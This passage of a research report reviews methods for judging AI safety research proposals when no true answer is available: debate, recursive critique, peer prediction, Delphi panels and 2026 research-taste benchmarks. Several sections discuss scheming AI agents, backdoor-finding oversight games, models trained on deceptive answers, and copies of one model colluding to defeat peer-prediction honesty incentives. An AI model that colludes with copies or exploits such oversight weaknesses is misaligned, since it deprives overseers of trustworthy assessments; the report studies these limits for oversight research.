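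*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the opponent's task. One debater, the prover, still divides the problem into parts, but the other, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. The estimator could give each of the 12 claims a probability of 11/12, consistent with one being false, and so reject the argument without finding its flaw. To win, the prover has to show that one of these probabilities is too high or too low, which requires knowing something about where the factor lies. If the prover hides the flaw again one level down, the estimator's probability will be off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of parts, or 1/144 here.

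This repair is clever, but it requires a stable argument, one in which small errors in the probabilities of the parts do not much affect the conclusion. Like the other forms of debate, the protocol also leaves the smallest questions to human judgement.

### Proposal A or B as a tree

To use any of these protocols, the head would have to break "Should I fund A or B?" into smaller questions, and those into smaller ones, until she reached some that a person could answer directly. Here are six questions that might lie at the ends of the branches:

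| Question | What would help to answer it | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Is A's sample large enough? | A statistical calculation | How small an effect is worth detecting |
| Do the existing lie detectors run on larger models? | Trying them | Almost nothing |
| Have B's researchers finished similar work before? | Their publications | What counts as similar |
| How likely is B to produce a usable definition? | The record of past conceptual projects | Which of those projects resemble B |
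| Do results from models told to lie apply to models that lie unprompted? | Experiments on both, as far as anyone can identify the second kind | How relevant the first kind is to the second |
| How much is a dependable tool worth against a chance of a new theory? | The laboratory's charter, if it covers the point | The weighting itself |

The first three questions are much easier than the one she began with. She could leave most of that work to AI systems and check it in an afternoon. The fourth and fifth are still fuzzy, and reasonable experts could answer them quite differently.

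She could divide the last question again by asking how many laboratories would use the tool, how much harm it would prevent, and how many researchers a new theory would influence. These factual questions are hard to answer but worth separating out. She would still have to decide how much prevented harm is worth one change in how the field thinks. Each further split removes some factual questions, so what remains is more purely a question of value.

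The outcome can depend entirely on that question. The two rival hierarchies gave proposal A 9 for tractability and 5 for importance, and proposal B 4 and 9. A scores higher if tractability gets more than 4/9 of the weight, or about 44 per cent, and B if it gets less. Even if every other answer in the tree is correct, moving the weight from 45 per cent to 43 changes the recommendation. Both debate theorems exclude such cases or require more resources to handle them, because a tiny change in one answer reverses the conclusion.

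In a debate, the two AI systems would presumably concede the facts quickly and argue about the weight, the only point on which either could still win. The protocol would then put the weighting to human raters. If 60 per cent of them favoured a figure above 44, a debater that predicted 60 per cent would be correct about the raters' views, but the head would still have to decide whether they were the right people to ask. The debate also wouldn't produce a better proposal C.

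### Contested subtasks and shared assumptions

Bowkis and colleagues make two objections to using amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate for safety assessments, which estimate how likely it is that the next AI agent is scheming. The first is that all three protocols assume one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each of the smallest subtasks. Experts will disagree on some of these subtasks, such as judging how relevant an experiment on a model organism is. A mistake there could invalidate every assessment that relies on the experiment.

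They grant that decomposition is useful whenever people can judge each subtask more accurately than the whole, but consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research. For the head, it seems to be true of most of the table, and it may even be true, to a modest degree, of the weighting. Someone reading a persuasive ten-page recommendation may never notice that it assumes a weighting, but if she is asked about the weighting separately, she at least knows what she is deciding.

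Bowkis and colleagues' second objection would apply even if every subtask had a good answer. In a debate, the parts of a claim are easy to recombine because they are steps in a deduction. The parts of a safety assessment are harder to recombine because they are uncertain pieces of evidence whose uncertainties are linked. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next agent is not scheming. All ten might rely on the persona selection model, the theory that a language model learns to play many characters and later training selects among them. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers could mislead in the same way.

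Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a reviewer begins with a 50 per cent chance that the agent is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely from an honest agent as from a scheming one. Then suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent would produce the same reassuring results as an honest one:

| Number of reassuring papers | Chance of scheming, independent papers | Chance of scheming, shared theory |
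|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 16.7% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 16.7% |

A reviewer who treats ten such papers as independent will underestimate the chance of scheming by a factor of about 170. More papers of the same kind can't bring the true chance below one in six. The reviewer would do better to examine the theory. If she could reduce the chance that it is wrong from 20 to 5 per cent, the ten papers would leave a 4.8 per cent chance of scheming. But choosing between 20 and 5 per cent is itself a fuzzy judgement, and it now matters more than anything in the papers.

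A debater could point out the theory that the papers share, if it noticed it. Bowkis and colleagues warn that some links are much harder to find, because a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them do. An AI system could instead select a few key papers, which would make the evidence easier to combine, but then the reviewer would have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using networks of conditional probabilities to map how the evidence is connected, as engineers do when they assess the safety of other systems, but somebody still has to draw the network.

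### Experiments on questions with known answers

Experimenters need to know the right answers to measure whether a protocol makes judges more accurate. Most experiments on scalable oversight therefore use questions with known answers, and make the judge's task hard by withholding information or choosing an unfamiliar subject.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested debate on questions about short stories. Human debaters who had read a story argued over the answer to a question, quoting passages to a judge who could not read the story. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 per cent when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Earlier experiments on the same set of questions, with only one or two turns of argument, had found no significant benefit. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play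 Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that AI judges also did better on such questions when the debaters had trained to win. This is fairly good evidence that debate helps when one side can point to a sentence in the story, but there is no such sentence to point to when the question is how to weigh one consideration against another.

Xueru Wen and colleagues (2025) studied recursive self-critiquing, in which one participant answers a question, another criticises the answer, a third criticises the criticism, and so on. They proposed that each task is easier than the one before, and reported encouraging results with both people and AI systems. But they used exam questions with an answer key. Finding an error in an algebra problem makes the next critic's job easier, but if a critic objects that a recommendation undervalues bold research, the next critic still has to decide how much to value bold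 research, just as the first did.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues examined nested oversight, in which a trusted model vets a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and vets the next. They had AI models of different strengths play four oversight games, including debate and a search for a backdoor hidden in code, and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. They calculated how often nested oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger than the first overseer, a gap at which the better chess player would score about 91 per cent on average. The success rate was about 52 per cent for debate and between 9 and 14 per cent for the other three games. These figures are discouraging, even though the games had clear winners.

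### When checking increases confidence in a wrong answer

Participants in a protocol may also defer to the AI system they are supposed to oversee. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 106 freelancers. Each answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They stated their confidence, read GPT-4's answer, did about 20 minutes of online research, and stated their confidence again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. One group also received the model's suggestions about what to look up.

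The suggestions did not help. The group that received them averaged 73 per cent and the other group 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions, so anyone who always agreed with it would have done slightly better than either group. When the model was wrong, participants on average became more confident in its answer after their research, and several said they had found nothing to contradict it. Their confidence rose less for its wrong answers than for its right ones, so the research was of some use.

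Part of the trouble was the quality of the help, since experts judged that only 39 per cent of the model's suggestions on the questions it got wrong would have led a non-expert towards the right answer. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested simple protocols and that their results provide little evidence about stronger ones, such as debates with several turns. In a preliminary experiment with an older model, they gave some participants a single AI-written argument for each option. These participants scored 73 per cent, not significantly different from the 75 per cent the model scored alone.

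Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people working with an AI system had outperformed both the system and people working alone. On factual questions, participants did worse when they talked to the system for longer. The researchers suspect that many people answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the system when they didn't. That is sensible on a quiz, but it provides no check on the system when people can't answer the question themselves. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about fact-checking research at Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) also warned that an assistant can improve raters' overall accuracy while making them worse on the cases where it is wrong. Her team chose fact-checking partly because its ground truth is arguably more objective than judgements of quality.

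The researchers in these studies had the answers, so they could see when people were deferring to a mistake. If the head spent 20 minutes looking into a recommendation to fund A and became more confident, neither she nor anyone else could easily tell whether she had learned something or had just failed to find an objection.

### Debate where people disagree

A few studies have tried debate on contested questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues had people with mainstream or sceptical views judge claims about COVID-19. Judges who heard two AI systems argue opposite sides were about 10 per cent more accurate than judges who heard from only one. This is encouraging, because many of the judges began with strong opinions. But researchers had evidence that could settle these claims, so the study tested the first kind of missing truth,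 where an answer exists but the judges have trouble reaching it.

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) studied a problem closer to the head's. The researchers assembled about 900 questions on which people tend to disagree, from moral dilemmas to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music, and gave them to five language models. A model either answered directly, compared two short answers that took opposite sides, or judged a three-round debate between two models. In every role, it could decline to take a side.

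Models that were mostly neutral when they answered directly became much less so as judges. On controversial questions, the share of neutral verdicts fell by 79 to 96 percentage points when they compared two answers, and by 35 to 75 points when they judged a debate. However, two of the models became more neutral after debates about ambiguous sentences. Radharapu and colleagues accept that a tie isn't always the best verdict, and the head still has to decide what to fund. But she would want to know if the arguments had left the matter open, and a verdict that only names a winner doesn't show this.

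Radharapu and colleagues also varied which models argued and which one judged. How often a debate produced a winner depended almost entirely on which AI model judged it. Whichever models argued, between 8 and 11 per cent of debates ended in a tie when Claude 3.5 Haiku was the judge, compared with between 62 and 65 per cent when the smallest Llama model was. These are older models, and the study used no human judges, who might respond more to what the debaters say.

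## Using agreement between judges when the truth is unavailable

Suppose the laboratory head asks ten judges to choose between the proposals, and eight recommend A. Their agreement might show only that her procedure is reliable, meaning it would give much the same verdict if she ran it again. It might also be evidence that A is better, just as two witnesses who have never met support a story by telling it the same way. Or the agreement might itself make A the right choice, as when a club votes on where to have dinner.

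Reliability is not evidence of truth, though it is easily mistaken for it. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too heavy is perfectly reliable, but it lacks validity, the property of measuring what it is meant to measure.

### How often committees agree

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested the reliability of its peer review. In 2014 its organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. The committees reached opposite decisions on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26 per cent (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*).

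*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version from 2021, in which two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 per cent. Each committee accepted about 22.7 per cent of the papers, so if they had chosen at random they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1 per cent. The real committees therefore disagreed about a third less often than they would have by chance. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

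The two committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. One picked 29 papers to highlight at the conference and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. In 24 cases, the committees reached opposite unanimous decisions, so a panel's unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems. Some of the disagreement was over borderline papers, and the disagreement rate falls to 16 per cent if near misses count as agreement. But even co-authors ranking papers they had written together disagreed roughly a third of the time.

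Grant reviewers do no better at agreeing with each other. In 1981 Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon had new reviewers assess 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation, and concluded that whether a proposal won funding often depended on who happened to review it. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) gave 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health to 43 reviewers and found no agreement about their quality. All 25 had eventually won funding, so they were harder to tell apart than a mix of funded and rejected applications would have been. The head's two proposals may be just as hard to tell apart.

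Low reliability limits validity. The two 2014 committees' average scores for the same papers had a correlation of 0.55. In the standard theory of measurement, a score's correlation with the quality it measures can't exceed the square root of its reliability, which is about 0.74 here. But high reliability doesn't guarantee any validity. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly but be wrong if they both accepted papers based on the number of references.

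Cortes and Lawrence also compared the scores with later citations, a rough proxy for influence. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, but among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones, which is much the same limitation that Hume's qualified critics have.

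Cortes and Lawrence warn that removing the inconsistency, as AI judges might, may not be an improvement, because varied errors can keep a particular type of paper from losing out every time. If every laboratory used the same AI judge and it underrated speculative work, a proposal like B would lose everywhere.

### Paying judges to be honest

Agreement between judges supports their opinions only if they report those opinions honestly. When the answer to a question can be checked, an organiser can encourage honesty by paying people according to how close they come to it. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 schemes for paying people when nobody can check the answer.

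The simplest scheme rewards two people when their answers match. A computer game from 2004 did this to collect labels for images. Lehmann explains the drawback with a picture of an Iberian lynx. A player who recognises the species does better to type "lynx", because her partner probably won't know which kind it is. Reviewers paid for matching one another would likewise withhold any special knowledge and report what they expected most reviewers to think.

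*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed a better scheme called peer prediction. It uses a reviewer's opinion of a proposal as a clue to what other reviewers will think of it. The organiser converts each reviewer's report into a forecast of another reviewer's report, then pays her according to how accurate that forecast is.

For example, suppose half of all proposals are good, and each reviewer independently likes 80 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. If a reviewer likes a proposal, it is 80 per cent likely to be good, so the chance that a second reviewer also likes it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the first reviewer dislikes it, that chance is 0.32. The organiser therefore uses the first reviewer's report to forecast whether the second will report "like", entering 68 per cent if she reports "like" and 32 per cent if she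 reports "dislike". He pays her 1 − (1 − p)², where p is the probability her forecast gave to the second reviewer's actual report. This is a proper scoring rule, a payment that forecasters maximise on average by giving their true probabilities.

| What the reviewers do | Her average pay |
|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.78 |
| She reports the opposite of her opinion, her peer is honest | 0.65 |
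| Both report "like" whatever they think | 0.90 |

Honest reporting is an equilibrium, because neither reviewer can gain by lying while the other is honest. But always reporting "like" is also an equilibrium, and it gives the reviewers a higher reward. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because the reports don't depend on the proposals.

People do find such equilibria. In a 2014 experiment by Alice Gao and colleagues, participants played a simple peer-prediction game many times and could see the possible payments. They soon coordinated on untruthful reports that paid better, while people paid a flat fee reported more honestly. Lehmann notes that the design made gaming unusually easy and that honesty took no effort. A flat fee might work less well for judging long proposals, because reading them takes effort.

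Later schemes stop paying judges for giving the same answer every time, often by comparing reports across many tasks. Judges could still coordinate on something irrelevant that is easy to see. If every reviewer favours proposals with short titles, their reports vary from one proposal to the next and predict one another perfectly. Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown showed in 2016 that this problem is unavoidable whenever judges can coordinate on clues that take little effort to observe. They found that a simpler scheme, in which the organiser checks some reports against a trusted evaluator and pays a flat fee for the rest, gives stronger guarantees than many kinds of peer prediction while using less ground truth. It requires a trusted evaluator, which the head doesn't have.

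### The Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction in its original form also requires the organiser to know figures such as the 80 and 20 per cent above, and he rarely does. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a way round this, the Bayesian truth serum. Each judge answers the question and also predicts what share of the panel will give each answer. Everyone who chose a given answer receives its information score:

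information score = ln (actual share ÷ geometric mean of the predicted shares)

The geometric mean of n predictions is the nth root of their product. Suppose 60 per cent of a large panel choose A and 40 per cent choose B, but every member predicts 45 per cent for A and 55 per cent for B. A scores ln(0.60/0.45) = 0.29, and B scores ln(0.40/0.55) = −0.32. A second component of the payment rewards accurate predictions.

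An answer scores well when it is more common than people predicted, even if it is not the most common answer. If the panel had predicted 75 per cent for A, the same votes would give A a score of −0.22 and B a score of 0.47.

Honesty pays because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. Someone who prefers A should therefore expect A to be more common than the panel as a whole predicts. (The example gives everyone the same prediction only to keep the arithmetic short.)

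Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy later used the idea to find correct answers. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say "yes". The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that most people get this wrong, so they predict that they will be outnumbered. "No" is therefore more popular than the panel predicted, and it is correct even though most people said "yes".

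This works because the minority know something that the majority do not. If 60 per cent of researchers preferred A when the panel had predicted 45 per cent, they might have noticed a real strength in the proposal, or they might equally have underestimated how cautious their colleagues are. A scores 0.29 in both cases, so the score cannot be used to tell them apart.

The "truth" in the serum's name is sincerity. A judge who sincerely underrates speculative work maximises her expected payment by reporting that she does.

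There is also less evidence for the serum than its fame suggests. Most experiments did not explain the scoring to participants and only assured them that honesty would earn them the most. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method, and it works rather well. In one experiment, people making real donations gave 44 per cent of their earnings. People asked only what they would give said 77 per cent, while those who were also told that honesty would earn them the most said 47 per cent. This shows that the assurance made people more honest, but it is little evidence about the scoring formula itself. Lehmann concludes that the evidence does not yet justify using these schemes in science, policy or business.

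### Forecasts that nobody can score

Forecasters face the same problem with questions that will not resolve for a century, or ever. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed paying them to predict other forecasters' forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

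To test this, the researchers recruited 1,284 people to make forecasts on ten tasks. Some were rewarded for accuracy, some were rewarded for matching the predictions of a group of proven forecasters, and some received neither reward. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. This is probably the best experimental result in the field. As Lehmann observes, however, participants in the second group had reason to think the forecasters knew more than they did. Two ordinary groups predicting each other might do worse, and an expert with unusual information would still have a reason to leave it out of their forecast.

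In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths, and each team tried to predict the other's estimates. The teams' median answers were fairly similar, but nobody could check them.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest extending the method to how informative a question is and how insightful an explanation is, which would bring it close to the problem this report addresses. But the argument that forecasters will naturally converge on accurate answers is weaker for these judgements. A forecaster asked to predict which research questions other experts will rate highly may do best by naming the fashionable ones.

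In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) propose a market that settles without observing the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last few forecasters get a flat fee. Everyone else is paid according to how much they improved on the previous forecast, measured against the final forecast instead of the truth.

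Suppose the previous forecast was 50 per cent and the final one is 70. Under the logarithmic rule, someone who moved the forecast to 65 per cent earns 0.7 × ln(0.65/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.35/0.5) = 0.077. Moving it to 90 per cent would lose 0.071. If everyone repeats the opening forecast, nobody earns anything from the score, so the market avoids the most obvious uninformative equilibrium.

The final forecast is a reasonable substitute for the truth because the last forecaster has seen all the others. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium if, among other conditions, forecasters start from the same probabilities and their private evidence is independent given the true outcome. The proof therefore applies only to judgements that have a true outcome. These may include "Proposal B will produce a usable definition if funded", but probably not "importance deserves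 70 per cent of the weight".

### When the judges are copies of one model

Guarantees of this kind usually assume that the judges share a prior (they would give the same probabilities before seeing any evidence of their own), do not collude, and each have a private signal (some evidence of their own that bears on the question). Suppose the head's ten judges are ten copies of one language model, all reading the same file.

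The copies share a prior only because the same training produced them all. If that training left the model too confident in cautious proposals, every copy starts with the same mistake, and the payment schemes reward each copy for predicting that the others will make it.

The ban on collusion fails even if the copies never communicate. An equilibrium guarantees only that one judge can't gain by lying while the others stay honest, but copies of a model that respond to the same incentive in the same way will tend to change their behaviour together. If always reporting "like" gets a reward of 0.90 and honesty gets 0.78, training on those rewards can move all ten copies towards "like" at once.

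The copies also have no private signals. Their answers can still differ, because language models choose words partly at random, but those differences are not evidence about the proposals. If six copies in ten recommend A, the head has learned roughly how likely this model is to recommend A. She could do somewhat better by giving the copies different evidence, such as the researchers' past publications for one and the results of a pilot study for another. Using different models may also help if their errors are not too closely correlated.

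### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tried peer prediction on language models. Several models answer a question. A separate and often much smaller model, which they call the expert, estimates how probable one model's answer is, first on its own and then after reading another model's answer. The second model's score is the logarithm of the later estimate minus the logarithm of the earlier one. If its answer raises the estimate from 0.1 to 0.3, it scores ln 3, or about 1.1. The idea is that a model that understands a problem can help the expert predict both the right answer and other models' likely mistakes.

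To test peer prediction in training, the researchers first made a small model less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, and it recovered most of its lost accuracy. The expert was about a sixtieth of the model's size, yet its scores worked better than the verdicts of an AI judge roughly as large as the model. In separate tests, AI judges did worse than chance at detecting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times.

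Qiu and colleagues also prove that honesty remains approximately an equilibrium when judges have different priors, provided that the pool is large and the priors are drawn independently from one population. Adding copies of a single model enlarges the pool, but the copies' priors are not independent draws.

The correlation between a model's peer-prediction score and its accuracy depended heavily on the subject. It was 0.66 across scientific and technical subjects and 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.33 across other subjects and 0.02 in the humanities. Qiu and colleagues suspect this is because models' priors differ less in scientific subjects. The near-zero correlation in the humanities, where the questions had an answer key, is a poor sign for questions like the head's, which have none.

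The method was also vulnerable to collusion. In one test with four copies of a model, honest copies scored higher when only one copy was deceptive, but deceptive copies scored higher when they made up half the group or more. Using a much smaller expert made the method more resistant to this. Qiu and colleagues also found that the method could separate honest from deceptive models when there were three of each from different families, so it does more than reward resemblance to an honest majority. They leave a guarantee against collusion to future work.

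### When one model finds another's answer surprising

A simpler method treats disagreement between models as a warning. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question and measured how improbable the words of the answer were under a second model. If the first model confidently gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, a second model that predicts "1941" will assign "1942" a low probability.

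The measure of success was the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer would get a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The usual alternative warning score is the first model's own uncertainty.

| Test | Second model's surprise | First model's own uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 0.727 | 0.595 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.623 | 0.584 |
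| TriviaQA (trivia, no supporting text) | 0.750 | 0.779 |

The gain on MMLU is substantial and didn't require a stronger second model. Models of similar size from different developers worked about as well there as much larger ones. Gorbett and Jana take this to mean that what matters on such questions is that the models make different mistakes.

Scores varied widely around the average, however. One pair of models reached 0.896 on MMLU. Another pair, nearly equal in accuracy, scored 0.42 on a version of TriviaQA with supporting text, where the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.847. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to mistakes that the models share. They knew which pairs had failed because every test had an answer key. Someone using the method on research proposals could not tell whether her pair was more like the first or the second.

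### Delphi and the pressure to conform

All these methods treat judges' opinions as separate, but judges can also learn from one another. One reviewer may know that B's researchers have just lost access to a model they need, and the others would want to hear that before deciding.

The Delphi method is meant to let experts share such reasons without the social pressure of a meeting. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed it at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Experts give estimates and reasons anonymously, a coordinator circulates a summary, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. Anonymity helps experts change their minds and makes a senior figure less able to dominate.

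There is reasonable evidence that the Delphi method improves accuracy. A 2001 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than simply pooling first opinions in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. They also beat ordinary group discussion in five of eight studies. Those comparisons required questions whose answers the experimenters could check.

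In an early Delphi exercise, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts a question with no known answer, which was how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a given amount. At first the highest estimate was 100 times the lowest, but by the end it was only about twice the lowest. The experts may have corrected one another's oversights or simply moved towards the middle, and the narrower range would look the same either way.

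In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions, such as the population density of Switzerland, and let some of them see others' estimates between rounds. Seeing these estimates brought the students' answers closer together without making the group as a whole more accurate, and it made them more confident. The students saw only numbers, whereas members of a Delphi panel also exchange reasons, which should give them something to learn from.

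The head could guard against conformity by recording each judge's verdict before any discussion and then circulating reasons without vote counts. Anyone who changed sides would have to name the fact or argument that persuaded them. If three reviewers abandon B because its researchers have lost access to the model, she can check that with the researchers. If they abandon it because most of the panel favours A, she should probably count their first verdicts.

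### Agreement and the four kinds of missing truth

When the truth exists but can't be checked, agreement can be strong evidence if the judges have separate ways of finding it. Suppose the head begins undecided and each judge is right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Eight votes to two for A would give odds of (0.7/0.3)⁶, or about 161 to 1, that A is better. If all the judges rely on the same piece of evidence, their joint verdict is worth no more than one judge's, or about 2.3 to 1. She can't tell from the votes alone which figure is closer, but she could test the panel on planted flaws or finished studies to see how often its members make the same mistakes.

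This is easier when the truth will eventually become known, because agreement has to substitute for it only until then. Lehmann points out that people keep their incentive to be accurate as long as an organiser might score them. Experts predicting whether ten studies will replicate have a reason to take care with all ten even if laboratories will repeat only one. The head could likewise promise to score a few of her judges' predictions in five years.

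Forecasters can agree on the answer to a counterfactual question, such as what proposal B would have achieved, but no later result will correct them if they are wrong. Markets that predict outcomes conditional on which option someone chooses don't solve this. Srinivasan and colleagues give the example of a health measure that governments adopt only when many people are already dying. A market would correctly predict more deaths with the measure than without it, even if the measure saves lives. Drawing lots between similar proposals would test only whether the panel's favourites do better on average.

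When the answer depends on somebody's purposes, agreement between judges can be evidence of an independent fact only if such a fact exists, as realists about value believe. Agreement can still be informative about the judges. If nine in ten researchers would give more weight to importance than to tractability, the laboratory's head has learned what her field values, and she may want to know why her own view differs. Agreement settles the weighting only if that is the accepted way to decide it. If the laboratory's charter leaves such choices to a majority of its five owners, three votes for tractability decide the matter, even if ten AI systems all favour importance.

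## How research taste and question choice are being measured

In 2026, several research groups built tests of whether AI models have research taste. No one can score a model against the true worth of a research question, so each group used a proxy. Some compared the model's judgements with those of experienced researchers or conference reviewers. Others looked at what a field went on to publish, or at how much computing a model used to reach a result. Models look better than experts by one proxy and barely better than chance by another, so interpreting a result requires knowing what its proxy leaves out.

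### Predicting what researchers prefer

*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests whether a model can read two proposals for AI safety research and pick the one that experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts, most of them derived from real proposals at an Anthropic fellowship. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four reading each one. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

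Before discussion, two researchers comparing proposals written for the same prompt preferred the same one 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after discussion, counting only judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept a pair only if one such researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear. For the 92 remaining pairs, researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher shared the preference an estimated 77 per cent of the time.

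The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, and the others all scored within the range that guessing could produce. Even the 60 per cent is weak evidence of taste, because if 19 models guessed at random on 92 pairs, the best would reach about 60 per cent between a third and a half of the time. But luck is a less likely explanation because Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent as it reasoned for longer, and improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

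Some of the models' errors had little to do with taste. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered their prompt, even though the models were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a prompt.

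The human standard is also fairly rough. Researchers had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals on their own, or six minutes per proposal, before an hour of discussion. One LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A model that matched these researchers perfectly would reproduce what they thought after a short read and a conversation, which may differ from what they would think after a week.

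### What the filter removes

Anthropic describes the last stage of the test's construction as keeping a "high-agreement set of preference pairs". This makes the labels more dependable, but it could also remove the cases where the truth is most in doubt. The recorded discussions give some idea of what the researchers disagreed about:

| Source of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
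| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| The prompt left unclear what would count as an answer | 5% |
| One did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| They expected different things of the world, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

The first four rows make up 37 per cent of the disagreements, and discussion can often resolve these. It is less likely to resolve those in the next two rows, which make up 44 per cent. One of these two rows concerns facts that nobody yet knows, and the other concerns the weighting problem that divided the two oversight hierarchies sold to the laboratory head.

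Baig and colleagues would probably have discarded a pair like hers. The two hierarchies put her proposals 2.3 and 1.3 points apart out of ten, or about 1.2 and 0.7 on a five-point scale. Both gaps are smaller than the two points their filter requires on that scale. The pairs they kept probably include many in which one proposal is better on almost every count.

Discarding the contested pairs makes sense because, when researchers split evenly, treating either proposal as the right answer would reward luck. A judge that fails on lopsided pairs is also unlikely to be trustworthy on close ones, so the models' low scores are informative, though a high score would be less so. A model that reached 77 per cent could perhaps replace a colleague's quick opinion on whether a proposal is hopeless, but it would still be untested on close choices such as A against B. One remedy would be to keep the contested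 pairs and ask models to predict how the researchers split. A model that answered "about even" would then get credit on pairs where the choice was open.

Experts seem to agree more when they judge something narrower than a whole proposal. For example, people can often agree that an argument against a position is poor, even if they never agree about the position. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests of reasoning on questions where evidence is scarce and nobody can verify the answer. In the largest test, LMCA, models rate 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. A model's score depends on how closely its ratings correlate with those of experts (Epoch AI).

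Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments, though other researchers independently rated some of them and agreed with her fairly well. LMCA makes up 60 per cent of the index. Another 20 per cent comes from a test of whether a model's answers are consistent, for example whether it ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone, and the remaining 20 per cent comes from decision-theory questions with right answers. On 10 August 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 out of 100. Cooper and colleagues put the practical ceiling at about 91, because disagreement between experts would limit even an ideal judge to roughly 85 on LMCA.

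The decision-theory test comes with another 130 questions about a model's attitudes, such as what it recommends in a famous puzzle on which experts disagree. These questions don't count towards the index because, according to Epoch AI, they have "no objectively correct answers". Tests of research taste could likewise use separate questions to ask whether a proposal would work and how much its success would matter.

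### Judging and running experiments

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can judge, before a study is run, if it could answer its own question. This is a more factual judgement than whether the question matters. They started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose reviewers score each paper's soundness separately from its overall merit. They kept papers whose reviewers broadly agreed on soundness and dropped those with middling scores. An AI model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results. This produced 1,099 proposals, 641 with high soundness scores and 458 with low ones.

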